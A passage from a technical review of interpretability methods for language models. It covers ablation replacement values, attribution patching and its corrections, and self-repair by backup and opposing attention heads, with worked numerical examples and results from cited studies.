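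The logit difference can also produce a false positive. In a corrupted run the wrong answer usually has the higher logit, so a patch that merely damages the model may narrow the gap and look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers separately. They also suggest measuring something inside the model, such as how strongly a known head attends to a particular word. This could help considerably with a weak mechanism, since a large change in one head may have only a small effect on the final logits.

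### How a replacement value causes damage

The second setting is the value that takes the place of the component's activation. Besides zeros (zero ablation) and averages (mean ablation), there are two other common choices:

- Resample ablation uses the component's activation on another input. The input may be a random one or, in what some researchers call counterfactual ablation, a matched corrupted prompt.
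- Optimal ablation uses a constant that disturbs the output as little as possible, which researchers find by training.

All four can also replace only a fraction of the activation, so full ablation is one end of a scale.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. If a component outputs 10.0 on half of the inputs and 10.4 on the other half, all its information is in the difference of 0.4. Mean ablation changes each output by 0.2, whereas zero ablation changes it by at least 10 and gives the later layers a value far from those they were trained on.

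Mean ablation can also give the later layers a value they have never received. If a component outputs 10 for one kind of input and −10 for another, and both kinds are equally common, the average is 0. Resampling uses a value that the component does produce, but half the time it is the value for the other kind of input, so the later layers receive false information rather than just losing the correct information.

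Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of harm from ablation. Deletion is the loss of the component's information. Spoofing is the damage from a replacement that makes the model treat the input as a different one, or that conflicts with what other components have computed. Because of spoofing, a component whose information is worth 0.2 could easily have a measured effect of 1.0, and so could a component with no relevant information.

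Zhang and Nanda found signs of such damage on the IOI task when they added random noise to a name in the prompt. In clean runs, the heads that copy the right name gave it an average attention of 0.58. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring an earlier group of heads, which normally determine where the copying heads attend, recovered only 49 percent of the logit difference. When they instead swapped one name for the other, which leaves a natural sentence, restoring the same heads recovered all of it. Noise also made one head that helps with the task appear to hurt performance by some measures, so an unnatural value can reverse the sign of an effect.

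Replacing activations with more natural ones reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that even moving activations along a single average direction produced values unlike the model's natural ones, although the resulting behaviour looked right. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that patching estimates include interactions between components, and that these interactions grow with the distance between the original activation and its replacement. This is another reason to prefer corrupted prompts that differ as little as possible from the originals.

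### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson define the optimal replacement for a component $A$ as

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x \, L\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the full model's output on input $x$, $M_A(x,a)$ is its output when the component's activation is set to the constant $a$, and $L$ is a loss that measures how far apart the two outputs are. There is no formula for $a^*$, so it is estimated by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean activation.

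Zeros, averages and randomly resampled activations carry no information about the current input, so each deletes everything the component contributed. If one constant does more harm than another, the extra harm must come from spoofing. A random replacement cannot do better on average than the best constant, because its expected loss is an average of the losses from the individual values it might take. The loss with the best constant is therefore the closest estimate of the effect of deletion alone.

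On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Li and Janson compared the ablation methods for every attention head and MLP. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1 percent of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7 percent of that from resampling and 33.0 percent of that from mean ablation. By their argument, about two thirds of a typical mean-ablation effect was damage from the replacement value. They measured loss on this task as a KL divergence, which grows roughly with the square of small changes in log odds, so the gap would be smaller in log odds, where 11.1 percent of the divergence corresponds to about a third of the change. That gap is still easily large enough to hide a weak component among the damage scores of others.

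The loss under optimal ablation was 88.9 percent of the loss under counterfactual ablation, and its ranking of the components was the closest to that of counterfactual ablation (a rank correlation of 0.91, against 0.59 for zero ablation). Where researchers can construct good pairs of prompts, they may gain little from training a constant. Optimal ablation is more attractive for behaviours with no obvious corrupted version.

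Later evidence is less favourable to optimal ablation. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, scored the connections in several models using three kinds of replacement value. Circuits based on optimal and mean ablation performed about equally well, and those based on counterfactual prompts performed better. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the circuits' behaviour differed from the full model's by an average of 0.30 with optimal ablation, 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.03 with counterfactual prompts.

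But the benchmark also used counterfactual prompts to evaluate the circuits, which favours circuits found in the same way. Counterfactual prompts did slightly worse than the other two on a model trained to contain a known circuit, where the score depended only on ranking the right connections highest. Mueller and colleagues also trained the constants separately from the circuit, which takes less compute than Li and Janson's procedure, and still found the method too slow for larger models. Their result is therefore a reason not to expect much from constants trained separately, but it leaves Li and Janson's full procedure largely untested.

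Optimal ablation has several limitations, especially for studying weak mechanisms. A component that outputs the same vector on every input scores zero, however much the model depends on that vector, because the best constant replacement is the vector itself. Mean ablation has the same problem. The optimal ablation score is also an average over inputs, so it hides rare mechanisms, as other averages do.

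Removing components one at a time also leaves their backups in place, whatever the replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well single ablations identify known backup heads on the IOI task, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zero ablation scored 0.60, resampling 0.69, random noise 0.70 and mean ablation 0.75. A method that also measures each head after removing others scored at least 0.94 with all four replacement values. The study did not include optimal ablation, but a better constant would not make an idle backup active. However, when Li and Janson search for circuits, they train constants for whole sets of removed connections, which avoids part of this problem.

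### A small effect under three replacement values

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, provide an unusually direct example of a small effect that depends on the replacement value. They extracted circuits for a copying task from five Pythia language models, separately for tokens of different frequencies. Some connections appeared in the circuit for only one frequency band. If these connections did something special for, say, rare tokens, adding them to the connections that all the circuits share should improve accuracy most on rare tokens. In the model with 1 billion parameters, the gains were:

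| Replacement value | Gain on the same band | Gain on other bands | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | 0.513 | 0.485 | 0.028 |
| Mean | 0.427 | 0.358 | 0.069 |
| Zero | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

The difference was statistically significant in all five models under resampling but in none of them under mean ablation, and it disappeared or reversed under zero ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the advantage probably results from resampling. Their other checks support this. For example, a second method of finding circuits showed no consistent advantage.

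The ablation results alone are weaker evidence than they appear. Zero ablation reduced the larger models to near-chance accuracy, so almost no difference could show. In the three largest models, the difference was larger under mean ablation than under resampling, but it varied too much to be significant. A small real advantage could produce these results.

### Fixing the settings before the search

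Five output measures and four replacement values give twenty ways to score each component. A researcher who tries them all and reports the largest result will find a small effect in almost any component. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could in principle prove them wrong. An effect found by trying many settings hardly meets this standard unless it also appears in a test specified beforehand.

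A workable rule is to choose one measure and one replacement value before the search, and a second of each to check the candidates. For most weak mechanisms, the first choices would be a logit difference and activations from matched corrupted prompts. KL divergence is a sensible second measure because it covers tokens other than the two in the logit difference. Mean ablation is a second replacement value that takes little compute, and optimal ablation is worth the extra compute for a short list of candidates.

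The researcher can also estimate the damage directly by replacing the activation with one from a different input that should carry the same relevant information. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes causal scrubbing, an existing test that resamples activations in this way. If such a replacement lowers the logit difference by 0.3, an effect of 0.2 from the corrupted prompt means little.

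Researchers should report the results under every setting they used, because these can differ widely. When *Circuit Condensation* (2026) replaced patching from corrupted prompts with mean ablation, some of its circuits scored 0.00, while another still scored 0.92. It also helps to state what a chosen setting can establish. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), for example, uses zero ablation as a deliberately harsh test, and treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely.

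However, a candidate mechanism should not have to pass under every setting, because some settings cannot detect it at all. For example, unchanged accuracy is not evidence against a weak mechanism.

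## Fast gradient scores and the components they miss

Once researchers have chosen the inputs, the output measure and the replacement value, they still have to score the components. Exact patching takes one forward pass per component for each pair of prompts, which is practical for attention heads. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, made 1,600 exact measurements of heads in the language model Qwen3-8B in 14 seconds. At that rate, all 1,152 of its heads would take about ten seconds per pair. Neurons would take much longer because there are far more of them. Kramár and colleagues counted 2.7 billion neuron activations for one long prompt in Chinchilla 70B, and patching them all would take a month at 1,000 forward passes per second.

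Attribution patching avoids this computation by using gradient estimates. Most of the estimates are good, but the method also produces false negatives, which are components with a real effect that it scores as unimportant.

### Three passes instead of billions

Let $M(a)$ be the output measure as a function of one component's activation $a$ on the clean prompt, and let $a'$ be the activation on the corrupted prompt. Attribution patching approximates the patching effect with a straight line:

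$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a M(a)$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M(a)$, evaluated on the clean run, is the rate at which the output measure changes with the activation. If the gradient is 0.4 and the activation falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the estimated effect is 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.2.

One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives $a$ and $a'$ for every component. One backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives every gradient. These three passes are enough to score every component in the model.

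The largest term this approximation leaves out is usually $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian). Making $\delta$ ten times smaller makes the estimate ten times smaller and this error a hundred times smaller. Attribution patching is therefore accurate for a component whose effect is small because its activation barely changes.

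Measurements in *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) support this. Zhang and Wang tested nearly 5,000 features from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. The correlation between estimated and exact effects was at least 0.9996. For attention heads in four models, the median error was 4 to 7 percent of the exact effect. For neurons, it was 33 to 35 percent when they patched the value before the activation function and 4 to 6 percent when they patched the value after it, so the later value is the better choice for scoring neurons.

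The estimates therefore fail when the activation changes a lot and the gradient predicts the result poorly, not simply because an effect is small. Kramár and colleagues describe two common ways this failure happens.

### Saturation

An attention head compares a query vector from the position receiving information with a key vector from each position that could supply it. Each comparison gives a score, and a softmax function converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, its weight is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is its score relative to those of the other positions.

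Suppose $s$ is 8 on the clean prompt, which gives a weight of 0.9997, and the corrupted key lowers it to 0, giving a weight of 0.5. If the logit difference is 4.0 times the weight, the exact effect is −2.0. But the weight is almost flat around $s = 8$, with a slope of 0.0003, so attribution patching estimates only −0.01. The estimate is nearly 190 times too small, and the key would probably rank far down the list.

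Kramár and colleagues found many false negatives among the keys and queries of Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. In many of these cases, patching the key or query changed the attention weights considerably, as expected if saturation caused the false negatives.

Their correction recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network:

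$$\hat{I}_{QK} = (A_{\text{patched}} - A_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla_A M$$

Here $A$ denotes the head's attention weights, and $A_{\text{patched}}$ denotes the weights after one query or key is replaced. A query affects the weights only at its own position, but a key affects them at every position that can attend to it, so a key's score is a sum over those positions. In the example, the change in weight is −0.4997 and the gradient is 4.0, so their product is about −2.0, which is the right answer. Correcting the scores for all the queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

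### Cancellation

The second problem arises when a component's direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10 percent, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. If the indirect effect were +0.90, the same 10 percent overestimate would change the total from 1.90 to 1.99, an error of only about 5 percent.

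Weak mechanisms are especially vulnerable to this. In the earlier example of an opposing component, the mechanism adds 2.0 and a later component subtracts 1.8, for a total of 0.2. A 10 percent error in the second number changes the total to 0.02 or 0.38, and overestimating the 1.8 by more than about 11 percent makes the total negative.

Kramár and colleagues' correction, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers. Each time, it sets the gradient through one layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero, which removes any indirect effect that passes through that layer. The score is

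$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat{I}_\ell\big|$$

where $\hat{I}_\ell$ is the estimate without layer $\ell$. With several prompt pairs, they average this over the pairs. The divisor is $L-1$ because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero.

Suppose a model has 24 layers and the whole indirect effect of −0.90 passes through one later layer. Dropping that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other 22 gives 0.01. These estimates sum to 1.22, and dividing by 23 gives a score of 0.053, about five times the uncorrected score.

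This is still only half the true total, and it would not equal the total even with exact gradients. GradDrop is better for ranking components than for measuring their effects. But it gives a score of about 0.04 even when the two effects cancel completely, so it can flag a mechanism that exact patching would score at zero.

Kramár and colleagues compared the direct and total effects of the three neurons whose ranks GradDrop improved most. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, which is strong evidence of cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

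### What the corrections achieved on Pythia-12B

Attribution patching with both corrections is called AtP\*. To compare methods, Kramár and colleagues patched components in the order each method ranked them, measured their effects exactly, and counted the forward passes needed to confirm the components with the largest effects. Ordinary attribution patching outperformed all the alternatives they tried, and AtP\* improved on it for prompts with a clear behaviour. On a prompt pair about Barcelona and Beijing, the attention correction accounted for most of the improvement among attention components, and GradDrop corrected the largest false negatives among neurons.

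Finding 90 percent of the largest components took much less compute than finding all of them, so the remaining false negatives were a small minority. GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because a component's effects may cancel on one prompt and not on another. They recommend both corrections for a single prompt pair. Across many prompts, they recommend only the attention correction for heads and plain attribution patching for neurons.

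These results concern the top of the ranking, because Kramár and colleagues used a summary measure that gives the top $K$ components a weight of $1/K$. They didn't test how close the scores were to the exact effects. The results are good evidence that AtP\* finds components with large effects, including some that plain attribution patching misses, but they don't establish that a component with an effect of 0.2 will have a score near 0.2. Kramár and colleagues also treated the average effect over prompts as the true effect. They saw a few components that responded only to a particular name, which this standard counts as unimportant.

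### Errors from the rest of the network

The attention correction fixes only the error from the softmax immediately after a query or key. According to Zhang and Wang, most of the error arises later in the computation. They compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the final output as that neuron's activation changes. The final output's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

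They therefore estimate the missing term $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$ for the whole network and add it to the score. This does not require the full Hessian, only its product with $\delta$, which a second backward pass supplies. The same term gives a warning of unreliable scores:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}$$

where $\hat{\Delta}$ is the ordinary estimate. A value near 1 means that the missing term is about as large as the estimate itself.

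For example, attribution patching underestimates the effect of L4H11, an attention head in GPT-2 small that detects repeated words. On the IOI task, the head's exact effect is 0.765, the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads, but attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th. The correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. For this head, $\tilde{R}$ is 1.32, well above the 0.3 that Zhang and Wang suggest as a threshold for suspicion.

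The correction can still fail under saturation. In the softmax example, it changes the estimate only from −0.01 to −0.05, because the curvature at $s = 8$ is almost as small as the slope. The warning works much better there, with an $\tilde{R}$ of 4.0. Dividing the replacement into small steps and correcting the estimate at each step also helps.

A more serious objection is that second-order corrections are slow. In a later comparison by Zhang and colleagues on a layer of Gemma-2-9B, these corrections took 18.7 seconds for 256 neurons. Exact patching of the highest-scoring neurons took 2.6 seconds and left a slightly smaller total error. Exact patching is therefore usually the better choice if a researcher already suspects a particular component.

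### Averaging gradients along a path

A gradient from a single point can mislead, so another approach is to average gradients from several points between the clean and corrupted activations. This is the idea behind integrated gradients. In the softmax example, where the exact effect is −2.00, the methods give:

| Method | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the clean activation | −0.01 |
| With one second-order correction | −0.05 |
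| Second-order correction in four steps | −1.80 |
| Average of gradients at $s$ = 7, 5, 3 and 1 | −1.99 |
| Exact recalculation of attention | −2.00 |

Following a separate path for each component, though, would take more computation than exact patching. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, ten points per head require 10,240 backward passes per prompt, while exact patching needs only 1,024 forward passes.

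The common version moves the whole input at once instead. It scores connections between components, or edges, and its name is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) credits it to Hanna and colleagues, in 2024. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes how it averages gradients along a straight line between the encodings of the two prompts. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

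$$\hat{I}(u \to v) = (a'_u - a_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M(z_k)$$

where $z_1, \dots, z_m$ are points on that line and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$. Ordinary edge attribution patching (EAP) uses only the gradient at the clean prompt.

The number of passes depends on $m$, not on the number of edges. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, used five points to score the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 200 prompts. Exact patching would have taken about 6.5 million forward passes. Zhang and Wang timed EAP at 1.6 seconds and EAP-IG at 4.9 seconds on the same architecture with 100 examples.

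EAP-IG changes every component together along the path, so an edge's score doesn't estimate the effect of patching that edge alone. For a weak mechanism, the score can be larger than that effect. In the earlier example, a heuristic adds 4.0 to the logit difference and a second mechanism adds 0.2. Removing the second mechanism raises the loss by only 0.0033, but if both contributions shrink together along the path, integrated gradients assign it 0.032, or 4.8 percent of the total reduction in loss. EAP-IG can therefore reveal a weak mechanism whose removal barely changes the loss while a strong one is present, but a researcher shouldn't report 0.032 as the effect of removing it.

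### Later variants and how they compare

Three later methods change or replace the gradient. EAP-GP uses a different path, which is meant to reduce saturation further. GIM changes the backward pass through the softmax. When one attention weight falls, the others rise and may partly make up for it, so the ordinary gradient tends to underestimate that weight's effect. RelP replaces gradients with coefficients from relevance propagation, an older technique that passes the output score back through the network layer by layer.

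Zhang and Wang measured errors on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 30.6 |

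GIM does worse than plain attribution patching in all four rows. But Zhang and Wang found that it reduced the median error over all heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4 to 2.6 percent. Their comparison used only 20 prompts and one model, but it suggests that a method can be poor for the largest effects and good for typical ones. Error on the top five is therefore a poor basis for choosing a method to find weak mechanisms.

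AtP\* has an error of 2.9 percent in the same median comparison, but Zhang and Wang wrote their own version of the method. Their description of GradDrop differs from what Kramár and colleagues published, so this figure is a poor guide to the error of the original AtP\*.

Zhang and Wang compared methods on six combinations of model and task in MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, measuring how far the resulting circuits deviated from the full model. EAP-IG's circuits deviated less than EAP's in all three combinations with GPT-2 small or Qwen2.5-0.5B, but more in all three with Gemma-2-2B. The five-step correction beat both methods in five of the six, with deviations between 0.017 and 0.054. These scores are for whole circuits, so a difference of 0.01 could come from one missing weak mechanism or from many small ranking mistakes.

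Elimadi's results are similarly ambiguous. In a GPT-2 small model given further ordinary training, the 4,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores reproduced 90 percent of the behaviour on IOI, but reaching 95 percent took 16,000 edges. Both counts are approximate because Elimadi tested only a limited set of sizes. Thousands of edges may each contribute a little, or EAP-IG may rank a few useful ones far too low.

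None of these comparisons reports the error of the estimates separately for components with small and large true effects. Zhang and Wang come closest by dividing components into quarters by exact effect, but they do this only for the warning score $\tilde{R}$. They measured how often it ranks an unreliable estimate above a reliable one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This rate was above 0.97 in the three quarters with larger effects, but they do not claim the same for the quarter with the smallest effects. That omission is less worrying because most heads do very little on any one task, so even a fairly weak mechanism may be outside the bottom quarter.

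### Checking the high scores and sampling the low ones

The evidence supports using gradient scores to decide where to spend exact measurements:

1. Score every component on each prompt pair, recomputing attention for queries and keys. Keep the separate scores as well as the average.
2. Patch the highest-scoring components exactly, by absolute value. The list should extend below the smallest effect of interest. For an effect of 0.2, that could mean every component with a score above 0.1.
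3. Patch a random sample of the remaining components, taking some from each part of the ranking.

The second step removes false positives, but it cannot find a component whose score is wrongly close to zero. Its results are also misleading about the errors in the rest of the ranking, as Zhang and colleagues found when they developed their Guided-AP method.

For each layer, Guided-AP makes 256 exact measurements. It divides the neurons into eight equal groups by the size of their scores and measures 64 neurons spread evenly across the groups. It then measures the 192 highest-scoring neurons that remain and adds the median error of the 64-neuron sample to every unmeasured neuron's score. On Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with spending the same time measuring only the highest-scoring neurons. Taking the median error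 from the highest-scoring neurons instead increased the average error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on IOI in Gemma-2-9B.

This is a good reason to sample low-scoring components, but the correction does little to find a particular false negative. It adds the same small amount to every unchecked score, so a neuron with a true effect of −2.0 and a score of −0.01 would still be missed. Both approaches already found nearly all of the ten largest effects, and the improvement was mostly in the accuracy of ordinary small scores.

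Errors can also recur across prompts, which makes a few exact measurements more useful. On factual prompts, Guided-AP estimated each head's usual error from a separate set of prompts and reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79 percent. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure increased the error by 52 percent. Zhang and colleagues had measured each head mainly on prompts where it scored high, which they think biased the correction. Researchers who want to learn a correction from such measurements should also choose the prompts at random.

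A random sample is better for estimating how common false negatives are than for finding a rare one. If 1 percent of the remaining components are false negatives, a sample of 64 has a 47 percent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance. If only one of 14,000 components is a false negative, a sample of 300 has about a 2 percent chance of including it. Kramár and colleagues also describe how to statistically bound the effects that remain undetected.

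Researchers can search for a single false negative by patching low-scoring components in blocks. If a block's effect is much larger than its scores predict, they can split it in half, patch each half, and repeat. About 14 rounds would narrow 14,336 neurons down to one. Kramár and colleagues found a similar method less efficient than attribution patching for locating the largest effects, but here it would only have to search the components that attribution patching had ranked low. The search works if the effects within a block roughly add up. Two effects of opposite sign can cancel out, so the search is worth repeating with different random blocks.

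## Mechanisms hidden by backups and opposing components

Even an exact measurement of a component's effect can be near zero when the component matters. The simplest case is an OR gate, where either of two components is enough to produce the output. Suppose the logit difference is 2.0 when component A, component B or both are active, and 0 when neither is. Removing only one leaves the difference at 2.0 because the other is still active, but removing both lowers it to 0. A search that removes one component at a time would therefore discard both.

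Patching in the other direction works better here. The researcher starts from a corrupted run, in which neither component carries the right information, and restores the clean activation of one of them. Restoring either one brings back the full 2.0, so the search finds both, although their scores add up to twice the total. This direction fails on an AND gate, where the output needs both components, because restoring only one has no effect. Removing either one from a clean run, however, eliminates their entire contribution.

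Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the total without counting any of it twice. Start with every component removed, put them back one at a time, and note how much the output rises at each step. A component's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \big[ v(B_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(B_i^\pi) \big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of components, $v(T)$ is the output when only the components in $T$ are present, and $B_i^\pi$ is the set of components that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. In each of the OR gate's two orders, the first component adds 2.0 and the second adds nothing, so each component averages 1.0.

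| Measurement | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one component | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restore one into a corrupted run | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Remove both | – | – | 2.0 |
| Shapley value | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for a real model. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small alone have $2^{144}$ subsets, so researchers have to sample some of the orders in which components are added. The values also don't show which component produces the effect in an ordinary run. Suppose B is a backup that stays idle as long as A is present. The output for each subset is the same as before, so A and B still get 1.0 each, although A ordinarily produces the whole effect. Restoring B's clean activation into a corrupted run no longer reveals B either, because B was idle when that activation was saved.

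Shapley values behave differently with an opposing component. In the earlier example, where a mechanism adds 2.0 and its opponent subtracts 1.8, the mechanism's Shapley value is 1.1, the average of its effect without the opponent (2.0) and with it (0.2). The opponent's Shapley value is −0.9. A score of 1.1 would at least draw attention to the mechanism, but it matches neither the 2.0 that the mechanism adds nor the 0.2 drop from removing it.

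### Self-repair in language models

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues reported it in 2023 for the IOI task, in which GPT-2 small must choose the correct name from two. Three attention heads, called name movers, copy that name to the output. When they removed these heads, other heads took over the copying. Researchers now count eight of these backup name movers. The same study also found negative name movers, which lower the correct name's logit.

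In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied factual recall after removing whole attention layers and found that another layer often compensated. This compensation occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training and would give a network an obvious reason to learn backups. They also found that late MLP layers lower the probability of the most likely token.

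*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what the negative heads do by studying L10H7, one of the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love", because the word has already appeared. L10H7 attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In the IOI task the copied word happens to be the right answer, so the head lowers the correct answer's logit. An opposing component can look harmful on a narrow task while reducing the model's loss on general text, as L10H7 does. To test this explanation of the head, McDougall and colleagues removed everything it does except suppressing words that the model was already predicting. This suppression accounted for 76.9 percent of the head's effect, measured by KL divergence.

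Copy suppression leads to self-repair because removing the name movers leaves nothing to suppress. McDougall and colleagues compared the direct effect of each later head before and after removing the name movers, and found that two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for 39 percent of the total compensation. Negative heads lower the logit of a name they attend to, and they attend more to a name that the name movers are copying, while backup heads raise the logit and attend less to such a name. Removing the name movers therefore makes the negative heads lower the right answer's logit less and the backup heads raise it more. Such a change in attention would be enough to hide a head's contribution from a researcher who looks only at the output.

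### How much of an effect self-repair hides

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on ordinary text instead of a single task. They removed attention heads one at a time by resample ablation and defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

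Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, mostly in the later layers. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens the model overcompensated, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. They concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain all of this, and identified two that contribute.

One is layer normalisation. Removing a head often makes the final vector shorter, so the model scales up everything that remains. If nothing else responds, the change in a logit is

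$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the removal. The same formula applies to a logit difference, and it is particularly unkind to weak mechanisms. In the running example, a heuristic adds 4.0 and a second mechanism adds 0.2. If removing the second mechanism also scales up the rest by 2 percent, the logit difference falls from 4.2 to 4.08, so the measured effect is 0.12 instead of 0.20. If the same rescaling accompanies the removal of the heuristic, its measured effect is 3.996 instead of 4.0. The error depends on what remains, which is nearly everything when the mechanism is weak.

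Rushing and Nanda estimate that layer normalisation made up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average. They capped each token's figure between 0 and 100 percent before averaging, and treat the result only as a rough indication. Researchers can remove the error caused by layer normalisation by holding its scaling factors at their original values during an ablation.

The other mechanism involves opposing neurons, which partly cancel what an earlier head added. When researchers remove the head, these neurons cancel less, which makes up for some of the lost effect. A few neurons usually account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last layer often made up for 10 percent of a head's direct effect. But the neurons involved change with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than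 16 percent of the tokens examined, so researchers can't identify the opposing neurons once and reuse the list.

Despite this, Rushing and Nanda see reason for optimism about finding circuits, because a few components have such large effects that even a considerable reduction leaves them above any sensible threshold. They add that unequal self-repair could cause researchers to wrongly include or exclude borderline components. Weak mechanisms are borderline almost by definition, so this reason for optimism doesn't apply to them.

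### Removing the main heads before scoring the others

The method of *Conditional Co-Ablation*, by Gong and colleagues (2026), looks for backups by creating the conditions in which they act. The researcher supplies a primary set, which is a group of components already known to matter, and scores every other component as follows:

1. Remove the component from the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
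2. Remove the whole primary set from the intact model and record the new output.
3. Remove the component as well and measure the further change.
4. Subtract the size of the change in step 1 from the size of the change in step 3.

For a component $u$ and a primary set $S$, the score is

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_0 - z_{\{u\}})$$

where $z_0$ contains the logits of the intact model and the other subscripts show what the researcher has removed. $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. It covers all tokens, so the researcher doesn't have to choose an answer to measure. Scoring 141 heads takes 283 forward passes per prompt beyond the ordinary run, which is affordable for heads even in much larger models.

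Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups are impossible to find without a step of this kind. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is absent, and let $b$ be the activation of a backup, which is 1 unless the researcher removes it. The output is

$$q + (1 - q)\,b$$

This is an OR gate. In the intact model, $q = 1$, so the output is 1 regardless of $b$. Removing the backup therefore has no effect, and the gradient with respect to $b$ is zero. An irrelevant component with the same activation also has zero effect and zero gradient, so any score based only on activation, removal effect and gradient must be equal for both. Once the primary set is removed, the output equals $b$, so removing the backup as well reduces the output to 0, while removing the irrelevant component still has no effect.

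In the IOI task, removing the primary set of three name movers lowers the logit difference between the two names by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing only the eight backups lowers it by 0.30. Removing all eleven heads lowers it by 1.30, about twice the sum of the two groups' separate effects.

Gong and colleagues scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen head from the eight backups above a randomly chosen head of another kind. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. GradDrop, the best gradient method applied to the intact model, scored 0.665, even though it corrects for cancelling effects. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers scored 0.758, lower than conditional co-ablation because it also gives high ranks to heads that were already important before the removal.

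The method's results depend heavily on the choice of primary set. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random trios of heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in the damage caused by removing them, and in how much their removal changed the output. With these trios as the primary set, the method scored about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers rather than to any disturbance of similar size.

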